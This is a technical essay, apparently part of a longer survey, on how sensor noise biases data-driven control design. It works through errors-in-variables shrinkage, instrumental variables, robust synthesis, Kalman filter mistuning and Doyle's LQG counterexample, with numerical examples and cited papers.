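Suppose a linear regression of the correct form, with $p$ coefficients, is fitted to $N$ records whose inputs are exact and whose outputs carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its average squared error on these records is $\sigma^2(1-p/N)$, because the coefficients have fitted part of the noise. On new records with the same inputs and fresh noise, it is $\sigma^2(1+p/N)$.

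With 10 coefficients and 20 records, the expected training error is $0.5\sigma^2$ and the expected test error is $1.5\sigma^2$, three times as large. With 2,000 records, they are $0.995\sigma^2$ and $1.005\sigma^2$. The finite-sample bounds above control this kind of generalisation gap, which closes as $N$ grows.

### Errors that shrink the estimate

The regression input can also be noisy. A designer who doesn't know the example plant's coefficient of 1.2 runs many one-step trials. Each trial starts from a random state $x_0$ with mean zero and variance 1, applies a random command $u_0$ chosen independently of the state, and records the readings $y_0$ and $y_1$. The sensor noise is white with variance 0.25. The designer then regresses $y_1$ on $y_0$ and $u_0$.

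Because the command is independent of everything else at the start, the coefficient on $y_0$ tends to the covariance of $y_0$ and $y_1$ divided by the variance of $y_0$. The noise in $y_0$ is unrelated to $y_1$, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance. For a plant with true coefficient $a$, state variance $\sigma_x^2$ and noise variance $\sigma_v^2$,

$$\hat a\;\to\;\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y_0,y_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(y_0)}=a\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_v^2}.$$

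The fraction is the shrinkage factor, and statisticians call the effect errors-in-variables bias. Here the factor is $1/1.25=0.8$, so the designer estimates 0.96 instead of 1.2, and an unstable plant looks stable. The designer still estimates the coefficient on the command correctly as 1.

If the designer wants each step to multiply the state by 0.8, the model gives a gain of $0.96-0.8=0.16$. On the real plant, this gain multiplies the state by $1.2-0.16=1.04$ at each step, so any deviation doubles about every 18 steps. A more aggressive target of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.46 and a real coefficient of 0.74, which is stable despite the same model error. The real coefficient is always 0.24 above the target, so any target between 0.76 and 1 gives a controller that is stable according to the model but diverges on the real plant.

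More trials make the designer more confident in the estimate without removing its bias. With Gaussian noise and no disturbance, the standard error is 0.066 after 100 trials and 0.0066 after 10,000, when the true value lies 36 standard errors from the estimate. *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates random error from bias for plants with many state variables by splitting the least-squares error into two terms. The first consists of products of independent quantities and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ samples. The second contains the product of each reading's error with itself, which averages to the noise variance rather than zero.

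Unlike white noise, a constant bias changes the regression's intercept but not its slope. If the errors in $y_0$ and $y_1$ have correlation $\rho$, the slope estimate tends to a weighted average of 1.2 and $\rho$, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. A slow drift with $\rho$ close to 1 therefore gives about 1.16, so it biases the estimate much less than white noise of the same variance.

### A good predictor and a bad model

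The estimate of 0.96 is the best linear coefficient for predicting the next state from a noisy reading, although the plant's true coefficient is 1.2. An unusually large reading is probably large partly because of noise, so the best linear guess of the state behind a reading $y_0$ is $0.8\,y_0$, and the best guess of the next state without a command is $1.2\times0.8\,y_0=0.96\,y_0$. Without disturbances, this prediction has a mean squared error of 0.288, while multiplying the reading by 1.2 gives an error of 0.36. Testing both models on held-out trials would therefore favour the one with the wrong coefficient.

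Feedback changes the conditions under which 0.96 is the best coefficient. The factor of 0.8 holds for states of variance 1, and a controller changes that variance. If it holds the state closer to zero, with variance 0.25, the factor falls to 0.5. If the state grows until its standard deviation is 5, the factor is 0.99 and the best coefficient is nearly 1.2 again. The commands also stop being independent of the readings, because the controller computes the commands from the readings. Stability depends on how the true state evolves, and the plant multiplies that state by 1.2 regardless of the sensor reading.

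### Shrinkage in behaviour cloning

Cloning has the same bias when the expert saw the true state and the learner sees noisy readings. This happens when a person watches the robot directly while the computer logs a noisy position estimate, or when a simulated expert has access to the exact state. If the expert applies $u=-0.7\,x$ to the example plant, regressing the command on the reading gives a gain of $0.8\times0.7=0.56$, and each step then multiplies the state by 0.64 instead of 0.5. The clone is still stable but converges more slowly. An expert with a gain of 0.24 just stabilises the plant, but its clone's gain of 0.192 is too low to do so. If the expert had acted on the same noisy readings as the learner, regression would have recovered its gain exactly.

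*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the problem in causal terms. Cloning fits the command the expert most probably gave for a given recorded state. A controller needs a model of how the expert's command would change if someone set the state to a new value. Measurement error makes these two relationships differ.

For modern policies, the shrinkage can be far stronger than the simple formula predicts. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained diffusion policies on 200 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm assembling a nut. The demonstrators saw the nut's true position, but Malili added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 12 mm to the recorded positions. The formula, with a linear model of how the nut's position varied, predicted that these policies would be 86% as sensitive to the position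 reading as policies trained on clean data, but they were only 23% as sensitive.

The explanation is that the policy has a second source of information. Demonstrators steer towards the object, so the position of the gripper, which the policy receives without noise, already indicates roughly where the object is. The relevant variance in the numerator is then what remains uncertain about the object once the gripper's position is known. Calling it $V$ and the noise variance $s^2$, the factor becomes

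$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}.$$

The linear fit to the demonstrations put $\sqrt V$ at 30 mm, but the policies behaved as if it were about 6.5 mm, which gives a sensitivity of 0.23. Malili therefore had to measure $V$ from a trained policy. From one measurement at one noise level, Malili predicted ten sensitivities at other levels, across two tasks and two types of network, with an average error of 0.025, whereas the classical formula was off by 0.37.

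In deployment, the gripper's position is no longer independent evidence of where the object is, because the policy moved the gripper there using earlier sensor readings. If the sensor reports the object 10 mm too far to the left throughout the approach, the policy receives the same inputs as if the object really were there. All 15 policies that passed the preliminary checks followed such an offset more closely than their $\alpha$ on recorded states implied. Malili had predicted this, and also that every policy would follow the offset fully, but only eight did. Policies with a smaller $\alpha$ tended to succeed less often, but in the test that compared the two, the level of training noise predicted success as well as $\alpha$ did. Malili, the sole author, worked entirely in simulation and trained only two copies of each policy, but recorded the predictions before collecting the data.

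### Instruments and total least squares

A designer who can choose the trials should first make the signal larger. Starting from states of variance 4 raises the factor to 0.94 and the estimate to 1.13. For a target of 0.8, the gain becomes 0.33 and the real loop is stable, with a coefficient of 0.87. Averaging four readings of each starting state raises the factor by the same amount if the noise is white.

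An instrumental variable removes the bias altogether. It is a measured quantity that varies with the true state but is independent of the reading's error. Suppose a second sensor also reports the starting state, as $y_0'$, with errors of its own. The designer computes

$$\hat a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y_0',y_1)}{\operatorname{Cov}(y_0',y_0)}\;\to\;\frac{1.2\,\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}=1.2 .$$

The noise variance drops out of the denominator because the two sensors' errors are independent, so the designer does not need to know its size. If the sensors share half of their noise variance, perhaps through a vibrating mount, and the next reading does not contain that shared noise, the estimate falls to 1.07.

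With a single sensor and a longer run, the previous reading can serve as the instrument. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of this estimator falls in proportion to $\sqrt{(n+m)/T}$ for $n$ state variables and $m$ commands, the same rate as with perfect sensors. They assume white noise, so drift would reintroduce a bias. They also assume random commands that do not depend on the readings. The plant must be stable, which excludes the example plant. Its state matrix must also be invertible, because otherwise some part of the previous state would not affect the next one.

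Open-loop data are hard to record from an unstable plant because it cannot run for long without feedback. *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control* (2026) recommends recording such a plant under a stabilising controller with a random exploration signal added. The current command then contains the current sensor error and is no longer a valid instrument, but the exploration signal still is, because the designer generates it independently of that error.

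*Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* (2026) uses present and past commands as instruments and warns that the method does poorly on small samples, in both average error and spread. A weak instrument has a small covariance with the reading, and the estimate is erratic because it divides by that small, uncertain number. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) applies the idea to cloning, using past states as instruments, with performance bounds that depend on their strength.

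Total least squares requires no instrumental variable, but it does require the relative sizes of the input and output errors. Ordinary least squares attributes the whole mismatch to the output, while total least squares finds the smallest combined correction to inputs and outputs that makes the equation hold exactly. *Range Space or Null Space* (2025) shows that this amounts to subtracting the square of the data matrix's smallest singular value, which represents the noise, from the matrix that ordinary least squares inverts.

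In the example, suppose the designer knows that the command adds directly to the state, subtracts it from $y_1$ and calls the result $z$. Without disturbances, the covariance matrix of $y_0$ and $z$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1.2\\1.2&1.69\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.2\\1.2&1.44\end{pmatrix}+0.25\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right has rank one, so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is the noise variance, 0.25. Subtracting it from 1.25 leaves 1, so the estimate is $1.2/1=1.2$, the correct value. The method assumes that the errors in $z$ and $y_0$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a disturbance of variance 0.25 also acts on the plant, $z$ has twice the error variance of $y_0$, the smallest eigenvalue becomes 0.346, and the estimate overshoots to 1.33. The overshoot is harmless on this plant because it leads to a higher gain and a loop coefficient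 of 0.67.

### Direct design from noisy records

Direct data-driven control, introduced earlier, works with weighted sums of recorded trajectories instead of a model. The usual target is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the gain that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands. For the example plant, the method assigns a weight $g_i$ to each trial such that

$$\sum_i g_i\,y_{0,i}=1,\qquad \sum_i g_i\,u_{0,i}=-k .$$

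With these weights, the combined trials are equivalent to a single trial that starts at 1 under a controller with gain $k$. If the records are exact and there are no disturbances, the weighted sum of the next states is the closed-loop coefficient, $1.2-k$, and the designer does not need to work out the 1.2. The program searches over the weights for the gain with the lowest cost.

With noisy readings, the weighted sum is instead

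$$\sum_i g_i\,y_{1,i}=1.2-k+\sum_i g_i\,(v_{1,i}-1.2\,v_{0,i}).$$

The search can now find weights for which the noise term cancels the other terms. Three trials are enough to make the sum zero with $k=0$, as if the plant returned to rest in one step without control. No other solution has a lower objective value, so the program outputs a gain of zero and the real plant diverges. This is overfitting in the strict sense, but more data does not fix it here.

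Regularisation discourages such weights. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) describes two penalties, which a more recent regulariser combines. One penalises large weights because they amplify noise. *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (2024) proves that a program with a penalty meant to promote robustness still returns zero gain as the record grows without limit. This may be because, as in the example, the squared weights needed to make the loop falsely appear perfect add up to only about $2.5/N$ with $N$ trials, so a penalty of fixed strength shrinks as trials accumulate.

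The other penalty acts on the part of the weights that is not a combination of the recorded starting readings and commands. If it is strong enough, it removes that part, and the weighted sum equals $0.96-k$. The program then reproduces the least-squares model, including its shrinkage, and a designer who aims for 0.8 again gets a gain of 0.16. This penalty therefore protects against the first harm but not the second.

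Recent methods account for noise when designing the controller. *Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* (2025) tracks how sensor noise and disturbances affect the closed-loop covariance, and designs an LQR gain from a single noisy run. *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) uses noisy input and output data, and limits the effect of the noise with bounds that hold with a stated probability.

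### One controller for every plausible plant

In robust synthesis, the designer assumes a limit on the sensor error, works out every plant that could have produced the records within that limit, and looks for one controller that stabilises them all. The designer does not try to identify which of these plants is the true one.

One trial of the example plant shows how this works. Let the error be at most $\varepsilon$, ignore disturbances, and suppose the record is $y_0=1$, $u_0=0$, $y_1=1.25$. A coefficient $a$ is consistent with the record if

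$$|1.25-a|\le\varepsilon\,(1+|a|).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $a$ lies between 1.05 and 1.5, and any gain from just above 0.5 to about 2.04 stabilises every plant in that range. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the range is 0.5 to 3.5, and no single gain stabilises every plant in it, because the upper end requires a gain above 2.5 and the lower end requires one below 1.5. More data helps here because further trials can only remove plants from the range. The method also doesn't produce a single estimate of $a$ that could shrink.

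With several state variables, the set of plants consistent with the data is hard to describe because unknown coefficients multiply unknown errors. Miller, Dai and Sznaier (2022), in *Data-Driven Stabilizing and Robust Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, approximate the problem by a sequence of convex programs. They tested this method on a plant with two state variables and two commands. Like the example plant, it is unstable, and its largest eigenvalue is 1.27. Initial states and commands were random values between −1 and 1. The table gives the percentage of simulated records from which the program found a controller under each of two stability criteria. Quadratic stability requires one quadratic function of the state to decrease at every step for all the consistent plants. Extended superstability requires the same of the largest state variable after rescaling, and takes less computation.

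| Error limit | Samples | Quadratic stability | Extended superstability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 8 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.11 | 8 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.14 | 8 | 79% | 40% |
| 0.14 | 10 | 86% | 61% |
| 0.14 | 12 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.14 | 14 | 99% | 89% |

Six extra samples nearly made up for the highest noise level. The paper mentions 50 trajectories, which cannot produce a figure like 79%, so the number of runs is unclear. Miller and colleagues also measured how much the caution reduces performance, using the $H_2$ norm, which measures how strongly the loop responds to random disturbances. The best controller for the known plant has a norm of 1.91. With an error limit of 0.08 and eight samples, the median robust controller had a guaranteed norm of 2.73 and an actual norm of 2.07 on the true plant. With 14 samples, the guaranteed norm was 2.20 and the actual norm was 1.93,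 about 1% above the optimum.

Whether a controller can be found also depends on the form of the error limit. *Controller synthesis for input-state data with measurement errors* (Bisoffi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a limit on the total squared error of a record with a limit on each error separately. For the total limit, it gives an exact test that finds a controller whenever a single quadratic function can certify one for every plant consistent with the data. For separate limits, it gives only a sufficient condition. Sensor specifications usually limit the error in each reading, and adding those limits into a total admits many error sequences that the specifications rule out. On a simulated distillation column with seven state variables and 200 samples, the exact test found no controller after this conversion, while the sufficient condition with separate limits found one.

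Both methods need readings of the whole state. Li, Bisoffi and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis from Noisy-Input Noisy-Output Data*, remove this requirement by treating a short window of past inputs and outputs as the state. The designer must know how long the window has to be, and the signal must be large compared with the noise. In their example, a chemical reactor with four state variables and two outputs, the commands ranged up to ±20 and the errors up to ±0.01. They stopped each of ten experiments after four samples because the reactor was unstable, and the resulting controller stabilised it. Two 2026 papers extend the approach to continuous time. *Operator-based data embedding for data-driven control of continuous-time systems from noisy data* uses readings of the state, while *Data-driven stabilization of continuous-time systems with noisy input-output data* handles the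 case where only outputs are measured.

All of these guarantees assume a linear plant and an error limit that holds. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so the designer has to choose one. If the chosen limit is too low, the true plant may fall outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies, while if it is too high, as with $\varepsilon=0.5$ above, there may be no controller to find. The sensor also remains noisy once the controller is running. When Li and colleagues left the noise on while one of their controllers ran, the outputs stayed near zero but did not settle there.

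## State estimators tuned to the wrong noise

In many controllers, a state estimator combines each sensor reading with a prediction from a model of the plant, and the control law uses the resulting estimate. The estimator weights each reading according to how noisy the designer assumes the sensor is, and this assumed noise level usually comes from training data. If it is wrong, the estimates are less accurate even when the plant model is exact.

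### The Kalman filter and its gain

When the sensor is a camera, a learned perception map computes a position from each image. Its output is the reading $y_t=x_t+v_t$, where $v_t$ is the map's error. The designer estimates the variance of $v_t$ by comparing the map's output with known positions.

Overfitting makes this estimate too low if the designer computes it from the images used to train the map. Fresh images from the same days would correct that, but they would not help on a rainy day if all the images show clear weather.

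The Kalman filter is the standard way to combine such readings with a model. Take a stable plant, $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+w_t$, whose disturbance has variance 1. The filter multiplies its last estimate $\hat x_t$ by 0.9 to predict the new state, then moves the prediction towards the new reading:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=0.9\,\hat x_t+K\,(y_{t+1}-0.9\,\hat x_t).$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the estimator moves from its prediction towards the sensor reading, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The mean squared error is lowest at $K=M/(M+R)$, where $R$ is the variance of the sensor noise and $M$ is the variance of the prediction's error. In the steady state $M=0.81\,KR+1$, where the first term is the variance remaining from the previous estimate's error and the second is the variance of the new disturbance. This gives $M\approx1.074$ and $K\approx0.915$ for $R=0.1$, and $M\approx1.484$ and $K\approx0.597$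 for $R=1$.

The filter can only use the variance the designer supplied, while its error depends on the true one. For a state coefficient $a$ and disturbance variance $q$, the estimation error $e_t=x_t-\hat x_t$ follows

$$e_{t+1}=(1-K)(a\,e_t+w_t)-K\,v_{t+1},$$

so with white noise of true variance $R$ its mean square settles at

$$P(K,R)=\frac{(1-K)^2q+K^2R}{1-a^2(1-K)^2}.$$

Suppose the perception map's error has variance 0.1 in clear weather and 1 in rain:

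| Filter | Gain | Error in clear weather | Error in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to variance 0.1 | 0.915 | 0.091 | 0.85 |
| Tuned to variance 1 | 0.597 | 0.228 | 0.597 |

The clear-weather filter's error grows ninefold in rain, to 42% more than necessary. The rain filter has two and a half times the necessary error on clear days. Their errors are equal when the true variance is 0.42, so the rain filter has the lower average error only if it rains more than about 35% of the time.

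### Accuracy against robustness

No fixed gain avoids this choice, as Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove. They define a filter's error as the sum of the steady-state error variances of all state variables, and its sensitivity as the rate at which this error grows with the sensor noise (formally, the trace of its derivative with respect to the noise covariance). For one state variable the sensitivity is

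$$S(K)=\frac{K^2}{1-a^2(1-K)^2}.$$

The clear-weather filter has a sensitivity of 0.84 and the rain filter 0.41. The error is linear in $R$, so these sensitivities hold for large changes too. Raising the variance by 0.9 adds 0.76 to the clear-weather filter's error and 0.37 to the rain filter's.

The theorem concerns the lowest sensitivity that any gain can achieve for each permitted error $\delta$. This minimum strictly decreases as $\delta$ rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter with zero gain. The Kalman filter is therefore both the most accurate and the most sensitive filter on this frontier. The filter with zero gain has no sensitivity because it ignores the sensor, but its error in the example is 5.26.

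Al Makdah and colleagues also derive the gains on the frontier, indexed by a multiplier $\lambda$. Dividing their equations by $\lambda$ shows that each of these filters is an ordinary Kalman filter for the noise covariance $R+I/\lambda$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The designer can therefore make the filter robust by tuning it for a noisier sensor than the one measured. If the noise variance may rise by up to $\gamma$, the filter tuned to $R+\gamma$ has the smallest worst-case error. In the example, where $\gamma=0.9$, this is the rain filter.

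The theorem assumes a stable linear plant with a known model, Gaussian noise and a constant gain, though Al Makdah and colleagues extend it to most unstable plants. The gain cannot be zero for an unstable plant, because the state diverges from the prediction unless sensor readings correct it. For the example plant with coefficient 1.2, the sensitivity cannot fall below 0.31.

The theorem does not cover their driving tests. The simulated vehicle is a linear model with a position and a velocity in each of two directions, so its eigenvalues are exactly 1, a case the extension leaves open. The vehicle followed its path better with the Kalman filter when the noise variance was at its nominal 0.1, but better with a robust filter when the variance rose to 2.5. The robust filter's $\lambda$ of 0.307 amounts to tuning for a variance of about 3.4.

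Al Makdah and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to measure how a perception map's errors were distributed in clear and in rainy weather. Neither distribution had to be Gaussian. They then tested six filters on the same linear vehicle with these errors. The most accurate filter in clear weather had the largest relative loss in rain, and the least accurate had the smallest. But relative loss is the loss divided by the clear-weather error, which exaggerates the contrast. In the scalar example, the relative losses are 8.3 and 1.6, a ratio of about five, although the sensitivities differ only by a factor of two.

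The trade-off concerns the size of random errors, and lowering the gain does little against a constant bias. If rain shifted every position reported by the map to the left, the clear-weather filter would pass on 99% of that bias and the rain filter 94%. An engineer could detect a wrong variance by comparing the filter's readings with its predictions. For the clear-weather filter, the difference should have a variance of 1.17, but in rain the variance is 2.69. The engineer can then retune the filter while it runs, provided that stronger gusts are not the cause. A policy with memory may learn to make such adjustments by itself.

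### No guaranteed stability margin

A wrong noise variance makes the estimates worse, but it cannot destabilise the loop if the filter's plant model is right, because old errors shrink by a factor $a(1-K)$ that does not depend on the noise. An error in the plant model or in the scale of the perception map is more dangerous.

With exact readings of the whole state, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) controlling a continuous-time plant through one command is guaranteed to keep the loop stable if the command is multiplied by any constant factor above one half. Replacing the exact state with a Kalman filter's estimate gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for linear plants with Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

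He proved it with an unstable plant that has two state variables, one command and one reading. Let $g$ be the weight on the state in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbance, and suppose the actuator multiplies every command by a factor $m$ while the filter's model still has $m=1$. The loop is unstable once

$$m\ge1+\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+g}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)} .$$

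With $g=\sigma=1$ the upper limit is 1.06, and it approaches 1 as either number grows. An undated note, *doyle counterexample*, calculates a lower limit of 0.92. Each of these controllers is optimal for its plant and noise, but a gain error of 6% or 8% destabilises it.

In a linear loop with a single sensor, scaling the reading affects stability exactly as scaling the command does. A perception map that overstated every deviation by 6% would therefore destabilise Doyle's loop, as would the 20% shrinkage that noisy inputs caused in the previous section's regression. A reinforcement learning algorithm that found the true minimum of the same cost function would produce an equally fragile controller. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) analyses a discrete-time version that remains stable only for scaling factors between 0.9802 and 1.0007.

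The problem still occurs in practice, as in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), which designs controllers for the LIGO detectors' alignment system. Every LQG design that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so a small extra delay could destabilise the loop. The paper addresses this by adding a bound on the loop's worst-case amplification to the optimisation.

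*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that any given LQG design tolerates some model error, with the amount depending on the plant and the noise. Doyle's result therefore does not mean that every LQG controller is fragile. Designers have to work out the margin for each case, as Doyle concluded.

Tuning the filter to the wrong noise can also restore robustness. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO* (2025) recounts that the loss of the LQR's margins prompted much research in the 1980s. One result was loop transfer recovery, in which the designer tunes the filter as though a strong fictitious disturbance entered the plant along with the command. In the calculations of *doyle counterexample*, a fictitious intensity of $10^6$ widens the range of tolerable gains to between 0.52 and 6.05. At $10^{12}$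 the range is 0.47 to 167, close to what the LQR achieves with exact readings.

This repair conflicts with the remedy for uncertain noise, because tuning for a larger disturbance raises the filter's gain while tuning for a noisier sensor lowers it. In Doyle's plant, increasing the fictitious disturbance's intensity from 1 to $10^6$ raises the gain for the first state variable from about 4 to 47. A designer who doubts both the plant model and the noise variance therefore cannot address both problems with a single change to the gain.

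### Staying near the training data

Dean and colleagues replace the noise variance with a bound on the perception map's error that grows with distance from the training data. If the error is at most $\varepsilon_0$ at every training state and changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance within a radius $r$, then it is at most $\varepsilon_0+sD$ at a distance $D \le r$ from a training state.

The controller determines how far such errors push the plant. If the plant would stay within $D_0$ of the training states with perfect perception, and the loop amplifies a bounded sensor error by at most $\Phi$, then $D$ is at most $D_0$ plus $\Phi$ times the perception error. Larger errors carry the plant further out, where the errors are larger still. Combining the two inequalities shows when this spiral stops:

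$$D\le\frac{D_0+\Phi\,\varepsilon_0}{1-s\,\Phi},$$

provided that $s\Phi<1$ and the right-hand side is no more than $r$. Dean and colleagues add this condition as a constraint when they compute the controller.

For the example plant with coefficient 1.2, the rule $u_t=-0.7\,y_t$, a disturbance of at most 0.1 and training data at zero give $D_0=0.2$ and $\Phi=1.4$. If $\varepsilon_0=0.1$ and $s=0.2$, the state stays within 0.47 of the training data. If $s=0.6$ instead, the bound is 2.1, which is not a guarantee if the designer measured $s$ only up to a distance of 1.

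The limit on $s$ for this loop is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71, and it is not needlessly strict, as worst-case conditions often are. A map that understated every deviation by 72% would make the loop's coefficient $1.2-0.7\times0.28=1.004$, and the plant would diverge. Dean and colleagues prove that the condition is also unavoidable for a whole class of plants.

They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from CARLA. The plant was a simple linear model of position and velocity, and one of the perception maps was a network trained on about 30,000 images. A conventional LQG controller, and another optimised for worst-case errors of fixed size, drove the plant away from the training data until perception failed. The constrained controller kept the plant close to that data.

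Measuring $s$ reliably requires many images. Even ten steps per radius in each of four state variables means about 10,000 images around every training point. The guarantee also requires that each state always produce the same camera image, apart from disturbances whose effect on the map is bounded. Rain changes the image at every state, so the measured $\varepsilon_0$ and $s$ may no longer hold.

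### Certificates for nonlinear plants

*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) requires only a simulator that returns the plant's motion for any state and command, not a known linear plant. It collects pairs of true and perceived states and fits a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a probability distribution for each prediction. For each perceived state, the fitted model gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability.

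They then train two networks together, a controller and a barrier function that is positive only on the safe states. The plant cannot leave the safe set if, for every state inside the ellipsoid, the controller's command keeps the barrier value from falling too fast. If training fails to meet this condition because the ellipsoid is too large, the algorithm samples the perception map again nearby and refits. This concentrates the samples near the edge of the safe set, where the controller needs accurate estimates.

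Sun and colleagues tested controllers from starting states in which the uncontrolled plant would become unsafe within a second. Controllers that treated the perceived state as the true state left the safe set within 10 seconds in 58% of runs for a simple car model, 85% for Cartpole and 61% for lane keeping in CARLA. The new controllers left it far less often, and adaptive sampling needed fewer samples than uniform sampling to reach a given level of safety.

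The word "certifiably" needs qualifying. The proof requires the barrier condition to hold everywhere, but training checks it only at sampled points. The proof also requires the ellipsoid to contain the true state every time, but the 95% figure applies to each state separately, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. If misses were independent, the chance of having none in 14 readings would be below one half.

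*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) handles both camera images and nonlinear plants. It compresses each image into a few numbers that vary linearly with the state, fits a bound on the remaining error as a function of the state, and optimises the path and the feedback together. The controller can therefore avoid places where perception is poor. In a simulated car park with a dark patch in the middle of the overhead camera's view, the car drove around the patch and reached its goal safely in 98.5% of 750 runs. A controller planned as if perception were perfect drove through the patch and succeeded in 93.5%.

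The car broke a safety constraint in 1.6% of runs, which would not have happened if the error bound had always held. The fitted bound covered 91.4% of test states when Leeman and colleagues calibrated it with 50 images and 99% with 500, so occasional violations are unsurprising. They also ran a wheeled robot through an office three times, and it stayed within the predicted region each time. A new environment requires a new bound but not a new network, though fitting the bound still takes images with known states.

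*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a finished controller, such as one that steers a rover around forbidden zones, against the worst perception errors within a given limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perception map's output while the plant runs, but relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most.

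Unfamiliar images are the hardest case for all these bounds, because nobody has measured the error on them. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) scores how unfamiliar each input is and assumes a larger error when the score is higher. The assumed error is the score multiplied by the largest ratio of actual error to score found on familiar data. A safety filter then alters any command that could cause a collision given an error up to that size.

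In a simulation of a four-legged robot, a standard safety filter allowed collisions in 2% of 100 trials under familiar conditions. With washed-out, fog-like light and a cube instead of a sphere as the obstacle, it allowed them in 97%. An adaptive error margin reduced this to zero. But the standard filter had no error margin, so the comparison does not show that an adaptive margin beats a generous fixed one. The robot also had no goal to reach, so excessive caution did not worsen its results.

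A model racing car, which did have a goal, collided with unfamiliar obstacle shapes in 18% of 1,000 runs with the standard filter and in none with the adaptive margin. When the unfamiliarity score came from disagreement among several networks, the car got stuck in 66.3% of runs. A score based on the curvature of a single network's training loss reduced that to 3.9%, but the resulting margin contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21% of the time. The collision-free runs therefore did not depend on a valid error bound, and Yun and Azizan rightly describe their safety assurances as empirical.

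## How feedback amplifies sensor noise

One bad reading can do lasting harm even if every later reading is exact. Suppose a network learned to control the example plant, which multiplies its state by 1.2 at each step, from records with states between −1 and 1. The network applies a gain of 0.7 inside that range and happens to output zero outside it, where it has no training data. With the state at 0.9, a correct reading would bring the plant to 0.45. If the sensor reports 0 instead, the network outputs zero and the plant moves to 1.08. Later readings are correct, but the state is now outside the training range, so the output stays at zero and the state grows to 1.30, 1.56 and 1.87.

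Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a controller's mistake changes its next input and can move the plant to a region where the policy performs worse. Noise also does harm inside the training region, because the controller responds to every error in the readings with a real command.

### The price of a high gain

Let the controller apply $u_t=-k\,y_t$ to the example plant. The state then follows

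$$x_{t+1}=(1.2-k)\,x_t-k\,v_t+w_t .$$

If the sensor noise and the disturbance are white, with variances $r$ and $q$, both are independent of the current state and the three variances add. In the steady state,

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac{q+k^2r}{1-(1.2-k)^2}.$$

The gain appears twice. A gain of 1.2 makes the denominator as large as possible, because each command then cancels the previous deviation completely. But the gain also multiplies the sensor noise in the numerator. For a disturbance variance of 0.01, the formula gives these state variances:

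| Gain | Perfect sensor | Noise variance 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| 1.2 | 0.010 | 0.140 |
| 1.6 | 0.012 | 0.286 |

Training on perfect sensors selects a gain of 1.2, which has more than twice the cost of 0.5 on the noisy sensor. Gains of 0.8 and 1.6 have the same cost with perfect sensors, but with noise the cost of 1.6 is over three times as high. The noise does not have to be large to make 0.5 better than 1.2. Their costs are equal at a noise variance of about 0.010, which is also the variance of the disturbance.

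Measured by state variance, the policy trained on perfect sensors has a shift gap of $0.140-0.010=0.130$. Part of this gap is unavoidable. The best gain for the noisy sensor is 0.497, so 0.5 is nearly optimal, and if the noise is Gaussian, no controller does better in the long run, even one with memory. Under the best gain, the next state predicted from all past readings is always zero, so those readings add nothing to the newest one. This holds because state variance doesn't penalise large commands. Sensor noise therefore unavoidably adds $0.064-0.010=0.054$, and the remaining 0.076 comes from using the wrong gain.

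The policy with a gain of 0.5 has a shift gap of only 0.044, which is less than the unavoidable noise cost. This is possible because its cost on perfect sensors is already 0.010 above the minimum. A small shift gap can therefore mean that a policy was mediocre even without sensor noise.

Lowering the gain reduces the effect of white noise but increases the effect of a constant bias. If every reading is too high by $b$, the state settles at $-kb/(k-0.2)$, which has a magnitude of $1.2b$ for a gain of 1.2 and $1.67b$ for a gain of 0.5. At a gain of 0.2, the controller no longer stabilises the plant.

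### Steep policies

A neural policy's gain depends on the reading. If $\pi(y)$ is the command for a reading $y$, a small sensor error $v$ changes the command by about $\pi'(y)\,v$, so $-\pi'(y)$ acts as the gain at that reading. The example plant is stable near zero only if the local gain there lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

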